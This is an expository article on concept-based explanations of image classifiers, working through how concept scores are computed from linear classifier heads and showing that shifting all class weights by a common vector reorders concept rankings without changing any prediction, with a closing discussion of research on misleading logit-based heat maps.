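# Concept-based explanations of classifiers and the invariance of their attributions

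## What a concept-based explanation says about a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might label photographs "fire truck" or "peafowl", or grade arthritis in knee X-rays. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers called weights. Nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from the weights. A concept-based explanation tries to give those reasons in terms of properties a person would recognise, such as "firefighter", "water" or "striped". It gives each property a score for how strongly it counts for or against a class. Many methods compute these scores from the weights, so two classifiers with different weights may get different scores even when their predictions are identical.

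Such explanations can expose faults in a classifier. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024), Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues adapted CLIP, OpenAI's model for relating images to text, to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They concluded from the learned weights that the class "fire truck" had become tied to the concept "firemen". To check, they generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of firemen with a peafowl. The classifier got every picture without firemen right, but only 5.3% of those with firemen, and it labelled 93.4% of those "fire truck". The two sets probably differ in more than the firemen, since a crowded scene leaves less room for the bird. But a smaller bird would not explain why nearly all the errors were "fire truck", the class already tied to firemen in the weights.

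### From a photograph to a probability

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, divide a classifier into two parts, and the division is a common one. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, turns the pixels of a photograph into a list of numbers, the embedding x. The classifier head, a single linear layer, turns the embedding into one score per class. For class k the head holds a list of class weights w_k, as long as the embedding, and one extra number b_k, the bias. The score is

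z_k = w_k·x + b_k

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. This score is the logit of class k. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_m) over all classes m

Exponentiating makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to one.

Suppose a network has a two-dimensional embedding and three classes, and its encoder maps a photograph to x = (2, 1).

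| Class | Class weights | Bias | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire truck | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 20.09 | 84.4% |
| Peafowl | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 11.4% |
| Lobster | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.2% |

A real network has hundreds or thousands of numbers in the embedding, but the arithmetic is the same.

In the last step, the softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the classes. A logit of 3 gives "fire truck" 84.4% here only because the other two logits are low; if they were 5 and 6, its probability would be very low. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) gives the softmax derivatives, which show that when the logit of another class m rises slightly, p_k falls at the rate p_k × p_m. Raising the peafowl logit from 1 to 1.1 therefore lowers the probability of "fire truck" by about one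 percentage point, although nothing in the "fire truck" row of the table has changed.

Class weights and embeddings are lists of the same length, so we can picture both as arrows in the same space. A class gets a high logit when the image's arrow points in a similar direction to the class's arrow. In the experiments of *Redesigning the classification layer by randomizing the class representation vectors* (2020), the classifier confused two classes more often when their vectors were closer together. Researchers can also represent a concept such as "firefighter" as an arrow in this space and compare it with the class weights of "fire truck".

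### Concepts and heat maps

Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, by default count any notion that natural language can describe as a concept. In work on images, concepts have included whole objects (a person), parts of objects (a beak), materials, textures, colours and properties of a scene (such as "sunny"). A concept need not be one of the classes. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also count clusters of similar samples that a network has formed by itself and that a person must then inspect and name.

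Calculation requires a stricter definition. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with intermediate values for partial presence. "Has wheels" is then a function on photographs, and a high value may help explain the answer "vehicle". The number a method obtains for one input is called the concept activation. In many methods it can be any real number, including one below 0 or above 1.

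The older and still common alternative is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance for the prediction. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) objects that a heat map shows where the model detected something but not what it detected, and a viewer may see something else in the same spot. For example, a bright patch over a firefighter's jacket could mean that the model detected the person, the reflective stripes or the colour.

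Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can tell from a heat map what a classifier relied on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. By testing the networks on pictures without captions, they could estimate whether each one relied on the object or the caption. Then they showed heat maps to 50 people, who rated how much the object and the caption had mattered to the model. People correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment covered only two kinds of heat map and an artificial task, so it doesn't show that heat maps fail in general, but it does show that people can study one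 without learning what mattered to the model.

### A class in general and one image in particular

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across a whole class or data set, such as why it calls things fire trucks. A local explanation concerns a single input, such as why the model called one particular thing a fire truck. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats the two as ends of a range, since one can also apply a global method to a subgroup of the data.

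Each heat map explains a classifier's output for only one picture. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures whose heat maps highlight the ears more strongly in one than in the other. A viewer who wants to know how much ears matter for "cat" has to look through the pictures one at a time and form an impression. Kim and colleagues' method gives one number for each pairing of a concept with a class, and in two widely used image classifiers it identified red as important for fire engines and stripes as important for zebras.

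Where a linear layer connects concepts to classes, the global and the local answer are linked by a multiplication. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, take the weight from concept to class as the concept's global importance, and that weight times the concept's activation in an image as its local importance. In the terms used from here on, the global number is the concept score and the product is the contribution:

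contribution = concept score × concept activation

A concept's score for a class and its contribution to a single prediction can rank concepts differently. Suppose that for "fire truck" the concept "firefighter" has a score of 4 and "red" a score of 2. In a photograph of a truck parked alone, "firefighter" has an activation of 0.1 and "red" 0.9. Multiplying score by activation gives contributions of 0.4 and 1.8, so "red" mattered more for this picture even though "firefighter" matters more for the class. Aysel and colleagues warn against listing the concepts with the largest activations as the reasons for a prediction. A concept can be plainly visible and still have a score near zero.

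In the model from *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), each class score is a sum of positive and negative concept contributions plus a bias for the class, so a reader can trace how the concepts produce the score. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) gives the usual interpretation of the signs. A positive weight means that the concept occurs together with the class in the data and supports the class in a new image, and a negative weight means that the two rarely occur together. This interpretation, which the paper describes as rough, assumes that zero means the concept makes no difference.

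### Concepts built in and concepts added afterwards

A concept bottleneck model predicts the concepts first and then predicts the class from them alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, and another that told 200 bird species apart by 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Because the class prediction depends only on the concepts, a user can edit a concept and see how the prediction responds. For example, if a radiologist decides that a "bone spur" is an artefact, she can change that value and the model computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues insist that such an edit shows how the model responds, not what a bone spur does to a knee.

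The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On the birds, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, and on the X-rays it did slightly better than the ordinary one. However, the method requires someone to label the training data with concepts.

The other approach, called post-hoc explanation, looks for concepts inside a finished model without changing it. Kim and colleagues intended their method for people who already have a working model and don't want to retrain it. The user defines a new concept by collecting example pictures, in some cases as few as 30. However, the model may never have learned that concept. When Koh and colleagues used a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers) to predict the bird attributes from an ordinary network, the probe was wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with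 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models.

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which Aysel and colleagues examine, are hybrids. They keep an already trained encoder, find a direction in embedding space for each concept from roughly a hundred example images, and train a new linear layer on the resulting activations.

An explanation of a finished model has to be checked for faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model computes. If the chosen concepts miss part of the embedding, the contributions add up to the score of a slightly different, reconstructed model. Kůr and colleagues prove limits on how far the two models can diverge. Models with built-in explanations seem to need checking too, although Kumar and Ahuja hold that they do not. Lee and colleagues report a well-known criticism of bottleneck models, leakage, in which the unit labelled "wing colour" also comes to carry other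 information that helps with the classification. The contributions then still add up exactly to the model's score, but the label on one of them is misleading.

The bird model of Koh and colleagues ends in a single linear layer, as an ordinary classifier does, but the layer takes concept activations as input instead of an embedding. Any ambiguity in the weights of a linear head therefore affects both kinds of model.

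### Invariance

If we rank a group of runners by time, converting the times from seconds to minutes changes the numbers but not the order. The ranking is invariant under the change of unit, as it should be, because the choice of unit is not a fact about the runners.

Invariance is easy to lose. Suppose the organisers of a race add one point per fault to each runner's time, and the lowest total wins. Anna runs 600 seconds with 5 faults and Ben runs 590 seconds with 12, so Ben wins by 602 to 605. If the same times are measured in minutes, the totals are 15 for Anna and about 21.8 for Ben, so Anna wins. The winner changes because the rule adds the time, which depends on the unit, to the number of faults, which doesn't.

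For explanations of neural networks, the corresponding change is from one set of weights to another that behaves identically. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for every input. They require an attribution method to treat such networks alike, and call this requirement implementation invariance. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the features of the input, a definition that does not refer to the network's internal structure. The requirement also matters in practice because a network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can end at either of two settings that compute the same function, depending on the random start. An explanation that differs between the two settings partly reflects that random start.

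One can object to the requirement that two networks with the same outputs get the same explanation. Kumar and Ahuja describe a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's internal computation, and two networks can reach the same outputs by different computations. An engineer trying to repair a particular network may well want to know about the difference. The requirement is more compelling for someone who asks which concepts drive the predictions, because for that purpose two models that agree on every input are the same model.

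Some established methods fail the test. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives a counterexample to one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the prediction score backwards through the network to the pixels. The counterexample adds neurons whose effects cancel in the next layer, so the output stays the same, but the heat map moves almost entirely onto regions of the image that have no influence on the output.

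If two sets of weights always give the same predictions, should they get the same concept-based explanation, and do they? The answer depends largely on what counts as the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues define the network's output as a number between 0 and 1, which fits a probability, while Kim and colleagues measure the effect of a concept on the logit. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes the logits but not the probabilities, so a concept score can be invariant if the prediction is the logits but arbitrary if it is the probabilities.

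## How concept scores are computed from learned weights

A bottleneck model has a separate weight for every pairing of a concept with a class, so its concept scores can be read directly from its weights. An ordinary classifier has no weight labelled "firefighter", so its concept scores have to be calculated. One can compare the class weights with a text embedding of the concept, split the class weights into concept vectors, or extract concept vectors from the embeddings of many images and calculate how much each adds to a logit. The earlier three-class example is small enough to work through by hand. Its class weights were (1, 1) for "fire truck", (0, 1) for "peafowl" and (0, −1) for "lobster", and its photograph had the embedding x = (2, 1).

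### Reading the weights of a bottleneck head

Given the concept activations c_1, c_2 and so on, the linear head of a bottleneck model computes

z_k = s_k1 c_1 + s_k2 c_2 + … + b_k

where s_kj is the concept score of concept j for class k, and s_kj c_j is its contribution.

A concept's learned weight can serve as its score only if the step from concepts to classes is linear, as in the bird model of Koh and colleagues. Their X-ray model passes the clinical findings through a small three-layer network. The effect of a bone spur on the grade can therefore depend on the other findings, so no single number can serve as its score.

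What a weight refers to also depends on how the model is trained. Koh and colleagues trained their models in three ways. In the independent version, the head learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted labels only when the model is in use. In the sequential version, the head learns from the predicted labels. In the joint version, the head and the rest of the network learn together, so training can adjust the concepts to help the classification. The best bottleneck model was trained jointly and misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential model. However, adjusting the concepts this way can cause leakage, which makes the weights harder to interpret.

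Some recent heads use only a few concepts per class. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), the training objective includes a penalty made up almost entirely of the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. A concept with zero weight may still be relevant to the class, since another concept may already supply the same information.

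Reading the weights also assumes that each label matches what its unit detects. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* gives two examples of a mismatch. An earlier model correctly predicts that one picture contains a lampshade and another a cat's leg, but its evidence peaks on the lamp's stem in the first and on the background in the second. The paper's own model computes a map of the evidence for each concept, averages the map into an activation, and standardises it before applying the class weight. Training on images with marked regions helped this model put the evidence in the right place more often than the best rival, by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points depending on the dataset.

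### Comparing class weights with a text embedding

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. To sort pictures into new classes, CLIP embeds each class name and picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes this procedure as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. The classifier has no bias, its weights and the picture embeddings have length one, and it scales the logits by a constant.

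In such a classifier, the class weights and the text embedding t_j of a concept are the same kind of object, so one can take their dot product as the concept score:

s_kj = w_k·t_j

Suppose the text encoder maps "firefighter" to (0.8, 0.6) and "feathers" to (−0.6, 0.8). The scores are then:

| Class | "Firefighter" | "Feathers" |
|---|---|---|
| Fire truck | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Peafowl | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Lobster | −0.6 | −0.8 |

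The class weights can also be trained further after the text encoder produces them. Păduraru and colleagues started from the embeddings of the class names and trained the weights on ImageNet. For each class, they then scored every concept by its dot product with the trained class weights, minus the concept's smallest dot product with any class, and ranked the concepts by this score.

For a single photograph, the dot product x·t_j can serve as the concept activation. In the example, it is 2.2 for "firefighter" and −0.4 for "feathers". The contributions to "fire truck" are therefore 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 and 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08, which add up to the logit of 3. The sum equals the logit because the two text embeddings have length one, are perpendicular and span the embedding space. A real list of concepts contains hundreds or thousands of overlapping embeddings, so the products generally don't add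 up to the logit.

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, deal with this by adjusting the concept vectors. They start from the text embeddings of up to several thousand concepts, then train the vectors to stay close to those embeddings while keeping the class probabilities close to CLIP's. To compute the logit for a class, they take the dot product of each concept vector with the image embedding and with the embedding of the class name, multiply the two numbers, and add up the products over all concepts.

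The researchers call the resulting explanations faithful by construction. The explanations are faithful to the new model, but that model only approximates CLIP. On ImageNet, its combined accuracy on classes seen and not seen in training was 48.1%, against 53.0% for CLIP, although the gap was about one point on a 100-class version. When the researchers put more emphasis on matching CLIP's probabilities, accuracy rose, but the explanations began to include concepts unrelated to the picture.

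A classifier that has never had any contact with text needs a translation first. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fit a linear layer that predicts CLIP's embedding of an image from the classifier's embedding of the same image. If the layer computes Mx + d, where M is a matrix and d a fixed vector, the dot product of the translated image with a concept is

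(Mx + d)·t_j = x·(Mᵀt_j) + d·t_j

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The vector Mᵀt_j therefore acts as a concept vector in the classifier's own space, and one can take its dot product with the class weights.

In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) compute a concept score that depends on the image. They find the direction in which a small change to the image's embedding most quickly increases its cosine similarity to a text's embedding. Then they measure how fast the class logit rises in that direction. For a linear head, this rate is the dot product of the class weights and the direction.

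One test applied this measure to descriptions that Text-To-Concept had chosen only for their similarity to the image. For a ResNet-50, a common image network, moving the embedding towards the top description lowered the logit of the predicted class in 39% of cases. A text can therefore describe a picture well without pointing in a direction that supports the predicted class. For a picture of a brambling, a kind of finch, Text-To-Concept chose descriptions that suit many birds, such as "feeding on ground", while the new method chose "orange mottled plumage". The new method's descriptions lowered the logit in only 3.6% of cases, but this comparison favours the new method because the test uses the same score that selected its descriptions.

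These dot products rest on the assumption that the text embedding of "firefighter" points in the direction that image embeddings move when a firefighter appears in the picture.

### Splitting class weights into concepts, or decoding them into words

A dot product considers one concept at a time. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, instead rebuild the class weights from a whole list of concepts that the user chooses. Their open-vocabulary concept bottleneck model writes the weights of class k as

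w_k = α_k1 t_1 + α_k2 t_2 + … + α_km t_m + r_k

and chooses the coefficients α so that the residual r_k, the part left over, is as short as possible. Taking the dot product of both sides with the embedding x gives

w_k·x = α_k1 (x·t_1) + … + α_km (x·t_m) + r_k·x

The coefficient α_kj is the concept score, x·t_j is the concept activation, and the last term is the residual, the part of the logit that none of the listed concepts accounts for. The equation holds for any list of concepts, even one unrelated to the task, but then the residual makes up most of the logit.

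Unlike a dot product, a concept's coefficient depends on the other concepts in the list. In the example, "firefighter" and "feathers" have coefficients of 1.4 and 0.2 for "fire truck", the same as their dot products, because their embeddings are at right angles. If "feathers" is replaced with "red", whose embedding is (1, 0), the coefficient of "firefighter" rises to 1.67. The dot product of "red" with the class weights is 1, but its coefficient is −0.33. The embeddings of "red" and "firefighter" overlap, and "firefighter" now contributes more to the first dimension than the class weights contain, so "red" needs a negative coefficient to subtract the excess.

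The decomposition is meaningful only if the class weights and the text embeddings share a space. To achieve this, Tan and colleagues train the network both to classify images and to place each image near the average CLIP embedding of its class. On the 200 bird species, the resulting model was 9% more accurate than the best earlier bottleneck model.

If the residual is large, a search can suggest which concepts are missing. The search looks through a large vocabulary for the concept whose embedding is most nearly parallel to the residual, in either direction. It then subtracts the best-fitting multiple of that embedding and repeats the process until little of the residual is left. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited combinations of concepts could rebuild the same residual, and that most would make no sense to a person.

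The user can also remove a concept such as "sky", in which case the method subtracts the best-fitting multiple of the "sky" embedding from each class's weights. The logits then no longer depend on the part of an embedding that lies along "sky", and the change in accuracy indicates how much the classifier relied on it. If the concept embedding t_j has length one, the best-fitting multiple is the dot product w_k·t_j, so a decomposition with a single concept gives the same score as the comparison in the shared space.

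Moayeri and colleagues turn class weights into words without a list of concepts. They pass each class's weights through their linear layer into CLIP's space, then into a captioning program, where GPT-2 completes the phrase "Image of a" with one word. They showed people a collage of images from each class and asked whether the word was relevant. People said yes for 95.14% of the classes with a ResNet-50, 94.48% with a Swin network and 92.18% with a DINO network.

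These figures show that class weights contain recognisable information about their class, but not that the classifier relies on what the word names. The name of the class, or of anything that usually appears with it, would also pass this test. The method also gives no numerical score, so it cannot rank concepts.

*Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) provides more recent evidence that the direction of the class weights carries meaning. When five networks classified ImageNet pictures using only the angle between the embedding and the class weights, ignoring the biases and the lengths of the vectors, accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most.

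They also compared one network's class weights with CLIP's text embeddings of the class names by checking whether each class had the same nearest neighbours in both. The neighbours matched better for class weights than for averages of up to 50 images per class, which is a good reason to compare class weights with text. But the test only measures which classes lie near each other, so it doesn't show whether a score of 0.2 for "feathers" means that feathers support the class.

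### Extracting concepts from the embeddings

Some methods look for concepts in the embeddings themselves instead of starting from words. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes these methods as having two steps. Extraction finds a small set of concept vectors that can approximately rebuild the embeddings. Importance scoring then measures how much each concept affects the output.

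CRAFT, one of the methods they cover, extracts its concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation. The user collects images of one class, stacks their embeddings as the rows of a table A, and decides on a number of concepts r. The algorithm then looks for two smaller tables, U and V, that contain no negative numbers and whose product UVᵀ comes as close as possible to A. For a single image this means

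x ≈ u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + … + u_r v_r

where the concept vector v_j is a column of V and the activation u_j is an entry of U. Since nothing is negative, one concept can never cancel another, which encourages a division into parts.

Other methods solve the same problem under different restrictions. ACE clusters the embeddings and allows each image only one concept. Principal component analysis allows negative numbers but requires the concept vectors to be orthogonal. Fel and colleagues compared these two approaches with non-negative factorisation on ten ImageNet classes. With a ResNet-50, non-negative factorisation had a relative reconstruction error of 0.57, which leaves out much of the embedding but is close to the 0.54 of principal component analysis. Its concepts also changed far less than those of principal component analysis when extracted from different subsets of the images.

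The factors come without names, so a person has to look at the images and name each factor. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) starts with named concepts instead. A language model proposes 25 concepts for a class, and CLIP rates how well each one fits each region of each image. These ratings replace U, which leaves only V to learn.

On 500 ImageNet classes, the method scored 0.902 in a test of how much removing the top concepts hurts the prediction. When the algorithm learned U in the usual way, the score dropped to 0.507, so the names influence which directions it finds. A rival method with unnamed factors did slightly better, at 0.939. The percentage shown beside each concept could mislead a user, because it is the concept's share in rebuilding the embedding and is computed without the class weights. A concept with a large share may therefore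 contribute little to the class.

### What importance methods compute on a linear head

Many methods exist for scoring the importance of an extracted concept. When the embedding feeds directly into a linear head, several of them come to the same thing. Putting the sum of concept vectors into the formula for the logit gives

z_k ≈ u_1 (w_k·v_1) + … + u_r (w_k·v_r) + b_k

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to u_j is w_k·v_j, whatever the activations are. The gradient-times-input method multiplies this derivative by the activation, which gives u_j (w_k·v_j).

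Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in their paper on implementation invariance, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline to the actual activations. It then multiplies the average by the distance between the two. With a baseline at which every activation is zero, the distance for concept j is u_j. The average of a constant is the constant itself, so the result is

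u_j × ∫₀¹ (w_k·v_j) dα = u_j (w_k·v_j)

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activations. Both methods therefore return the concept score w_k·v_j times the concept activation u_j. Occlusion, which sets one activation to zero and records how far the logit falls, gives the same number. The appendix of Fel and colleagues has an extra factor of one half in the result for integrated gradients. It must be a slip, since the contributions would then explain only half of the change in the logit, but it does not affect the ranking.

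In the running example, suppose the extraction finds the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which a person labels "red" and "ladder". The photograph's embedding (2, 1) is their sum, so both activations are 1. The concept scores for "fire truck" are 1 and 2, and the contributions add up to the logit of 3.

Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, a random-masking method, are optimal in this setting on three tests. The deletion test measures how quickly the logit falls as concepts are removed in order of importance. The insertion test starts with no concepts and measures how quickly the logit rises as they are added back. The third test measures how well the total importance of a random group of concepts correlates with the fall in the logit when that group is removed.

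Concept contributions are additive, so removing a group of concepts lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions. No order of removal can therefore lower the logit faster than going from the largest contribution to the smallest. Additivity also makes the correlation in the third test exactly 1.

Other methods have no such guarantee. The derivative alone is the concept score, which can rank concepts differently from their contributions. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variance is due to each concept when the concepts' activations are scaled at random. On a linear head, a concept's index is proportional to the square of its contribution, so it doesn't show whether the concept counts for or against the class.

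The theorems assume the extracted concepts are given, and success is defined on the logit of a single class. They do not establish that the concepts are the right ones, and they do not carry over to probabilities because the softmax is not additive.

They also apply only to the last layer. When Fel and colleagues ran the tests on different layers of a ResNet-50, the later layers did better. *CE-FAM* (2025), however, argues that methods confined to the last layer miss concepts that exist only in earlier ones. It proposes masking parts of the network's activations and recording how the class score changes. This works at any layer, but the result is no longer a simple product of two numbers.

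Averaging the contributions over many images gives a description of a whole class. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They extracted 32,000 concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few of its many concept vectors. They then multiplied each concept's average activation by the dot product of its vector with the weights of a classifier trained on top of DINOv2. Some of the concepts that mattered for classification respond everywhere in a picture except on the object itself, which a person starting with a list of words would probably not have thought to test for.

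### One class at a time

The four calculations differ in what their contributions add up to:

| Calculation | Concept score | Concept activation | Sum of the contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck head | s_kj | c_j | The logit without its bias |
| Shared image-text space | w_k·t_j | x·t_j | Usually not the logit |
| Decomposition | α_kj | x·t_j | The logit without its bias and the residual term |
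| Extracted concepts | w_k·v_j | u_j | The logit of the rebuilt embedding, without its bias |

In every row, the concept score comes from the weights of class k alone. Its sign and size are usually interpreted as if the values of those weights had a fixed meaning.

"Feathers" received a positive score of 0.2 for "fire truck", but moving the photograph's embedding one unit in the direction of "feathers" makes "fire truck" less probable. The logit of "fire truck" rises from 3 to 3.2, while that of "peafowl" rises from 1 to 1.8 and that of "lobster" falls from 0 to −0.8. After the softmax, the probability of "fire truck" falls from 84.4% to 79.1%.

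## Different weights that give the same predictions

The score of 0.2 for "feathers" can become negative without changing the predictions. Adding the vector (0.3, −0.4) to the weights of all three classes changes them to (1.3, 0.6), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.3, −1.4). For the photograph with the embedding (2, 1), every logit rises by 0.2, so "fire truck" keeps its probability of 84.4%. The "firefighter" scores also stay the same, but the score of "feathers" for "fire truck" drops from 0.2 to −0.3. Someone reading the new weights would conclude that feathers count against the class.

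### The common shift

A common shift adds the same vector δ to the weights of every class. The logit of class k becomes

z'_k = (w_k + δ)·x + b_k = z_k + δ·x

The amount δ·x varies from picture to picture, but for any one picture it is the same in every class. The softmax then gives

p'_k = exp(z_k + δ·x) / sum of exp(z_m + δ·x) over all classes m

Since exp(z + δ·x) equals exp(z) × exp(δ·x), the factor exp(δ·x) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. It cancels, so p'_k = p_k for every picture and every class. Adding the same constant to all the biases leaves the predictions unchanged for the same reason, and it doesn't affect the concept scores.

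For a softmax head on a fixed embedding, there is no other freedom. The probabilities of two classes satisfy

log(p_k / p_m) = (w_k − w_m)·x + b_k − b_m

If two heads always give the same probabilities, and the embeddings vary in every direction, the difference w_k − w_m must be the same in both heads for every pair of classes. The two heads can then differ only by the same vector added to every class's weights.

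When the concept score is a dot product with a concept vector v_j, the shift changes it to

(w_k + δ)·v_j = w_k·v_j + δ·v_j

In a bottleneck head, δ has one entry per concept, and the shift adds that entry to the concept's score. When the score comes from decomposing the class weights into a list of concepts, the shift adds δ's coefficient for that concept. The amount added depends on the concept but is always the same for every class.

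For a single concept, then, the order of the classes survives, and so do the gaps between their scores. The order of the concepts within a class does not, because each concept receives a different amount. If the concept vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, a shift can produce any ranking at all. To give class k the scores a_1, a_2 and so on, one needs a δ with

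δ·v_j = a_j − w_k·v_j for every concept j

and a system of linear equations with independent left-hand sides always has a solution. In a bottleneck head there is nothing to solve, since one can choose each entry of δ separately. With overlapping concept vectors some rankings may be impossible. For instance, a concept vector exactly halfway between two others always gets the average of their scores, so it can never come out on top. And one can choose the ranking freely for only one class, because the fixed gaps then determine the scores of all the others.

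### A reversed ranking

Suppose a bottleneck model uses the concepts "road", "firefighter" and "water" to tell three vehicles apart. The table shows its concept scores before and after adding (−7, 0, +6) to every class's scores.

| Class | Road | Firefighter | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire truck | 7 → 0 | 6 → 6 | 1 → 7 |
| Ambulance | 7 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 7 |
| Canoe | 1 → −6 | 1 → 1 | 7 → 13 |

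The shift reverses the ranking for "fire truck", from road, firefighter, water to water, firefighter, road. A reader could easily rationalize the new ranking, since fire trucks carry water.

A picture of a fire truck on a wet road might have activations of 1 for "road", 0.5 for "firefighter" and 0.2 for "water". If the biases are zero, the logits are 10.2 for "fire truck", 8.2 for "ambulance" and 2.9 for "canoe" before the shift, and 4.4, 2.4 and −2.9 after it. The shift lowers every logit by 5.8, so the probabilities stay at 88.0%, 11.9% and 0.1%. The explanation of this picture also changes. The contributions of the three concepts to "fire truck" go from 7, 3 and 0.2 to 0, 3 and 1.4, which moves "road" from first place to last.

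In both versions, "road" counts 6 points more for "fire truck" than for "canoe", and the weights for "fire truck" and "ambulance" differ only for "firefighter", by 4 points. Methods that subtract another class's score, or an average over classes, use these fixed differences.

Some current methods discard even the order of the classes. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) defines a concept's importance for a class as the absolute value of its weight. In the table, the absolute scores of "road" are 7, 7 and 1 before the shift and 0, 0 and 6 after it, so the canoe changes from the class for which "road" matters least to the only class for which it matters.

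The optimality proofs of Fel and colleagues apply to each set of weights separately, so they can't be used to choose between the two rankings. With the original weights, the logit of "fire truck" falls fastest if "road" is removed first. With the shifted weights, removing "road" doesn't change that logit, and "firefighter" should be removed first. Each order is optimal for its own logit, though both sets of weights define the same classifier.

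### Demonstrations on image classifiers

Statisticians knew about this ambiguity before it came up in work on explaining neural networks. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, write that the weights of such a model are "not estimable without constraints", because shifted weights give identical probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, applied the same point to heat maps. Many heat maps use the gradient of a logit, which measures how fast the logit changes as each pixel changes. Adding the same function g of the picture to all the logits changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, but leaves the probabilities and the training loss the same. Shifting the weights of every class by the same vector δ is the special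 case g(x) = δ·x.

They conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own, and recommend that tests which delete pixels measure the change in probability or accuracy, not only in the logit. They then ask why the heat maps of ordinary networks so often look sensible if the gradients can be anything. They hypothesize that the logits also act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. Heat maps became more structured when training improved this implicit model and less structured when training damaged it. If they are right, a sensible-looking heat map may reflect what the network has learned about the pictures in general rather than how it tells the classes apart.

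Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, exploited this ambiguity. In VGG19, a standard image network, they summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. The predictions did not change. Before the alteration, Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, highlighted a football in one picture and a dog in another. When computed from the altered network's logits, it highlighted the top-left corner in both. The alteration had no effect on maps computed from the probabilities.

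Further training does not repair the network, because the added quantity does not affect the probabilities and the derivative of the loss with respect to it is therefore zero. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone could upload such a model to a public repository, and that users would find the alteration hard to notice because every output is correct. The alteration is artificial, though, and there is no reason for an ordinary network to add its top-left corner to every logit. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), the same researchers argue that two ordinary training runs could also end with equal outputs and very different logit gradients, but they show only that this is possible.

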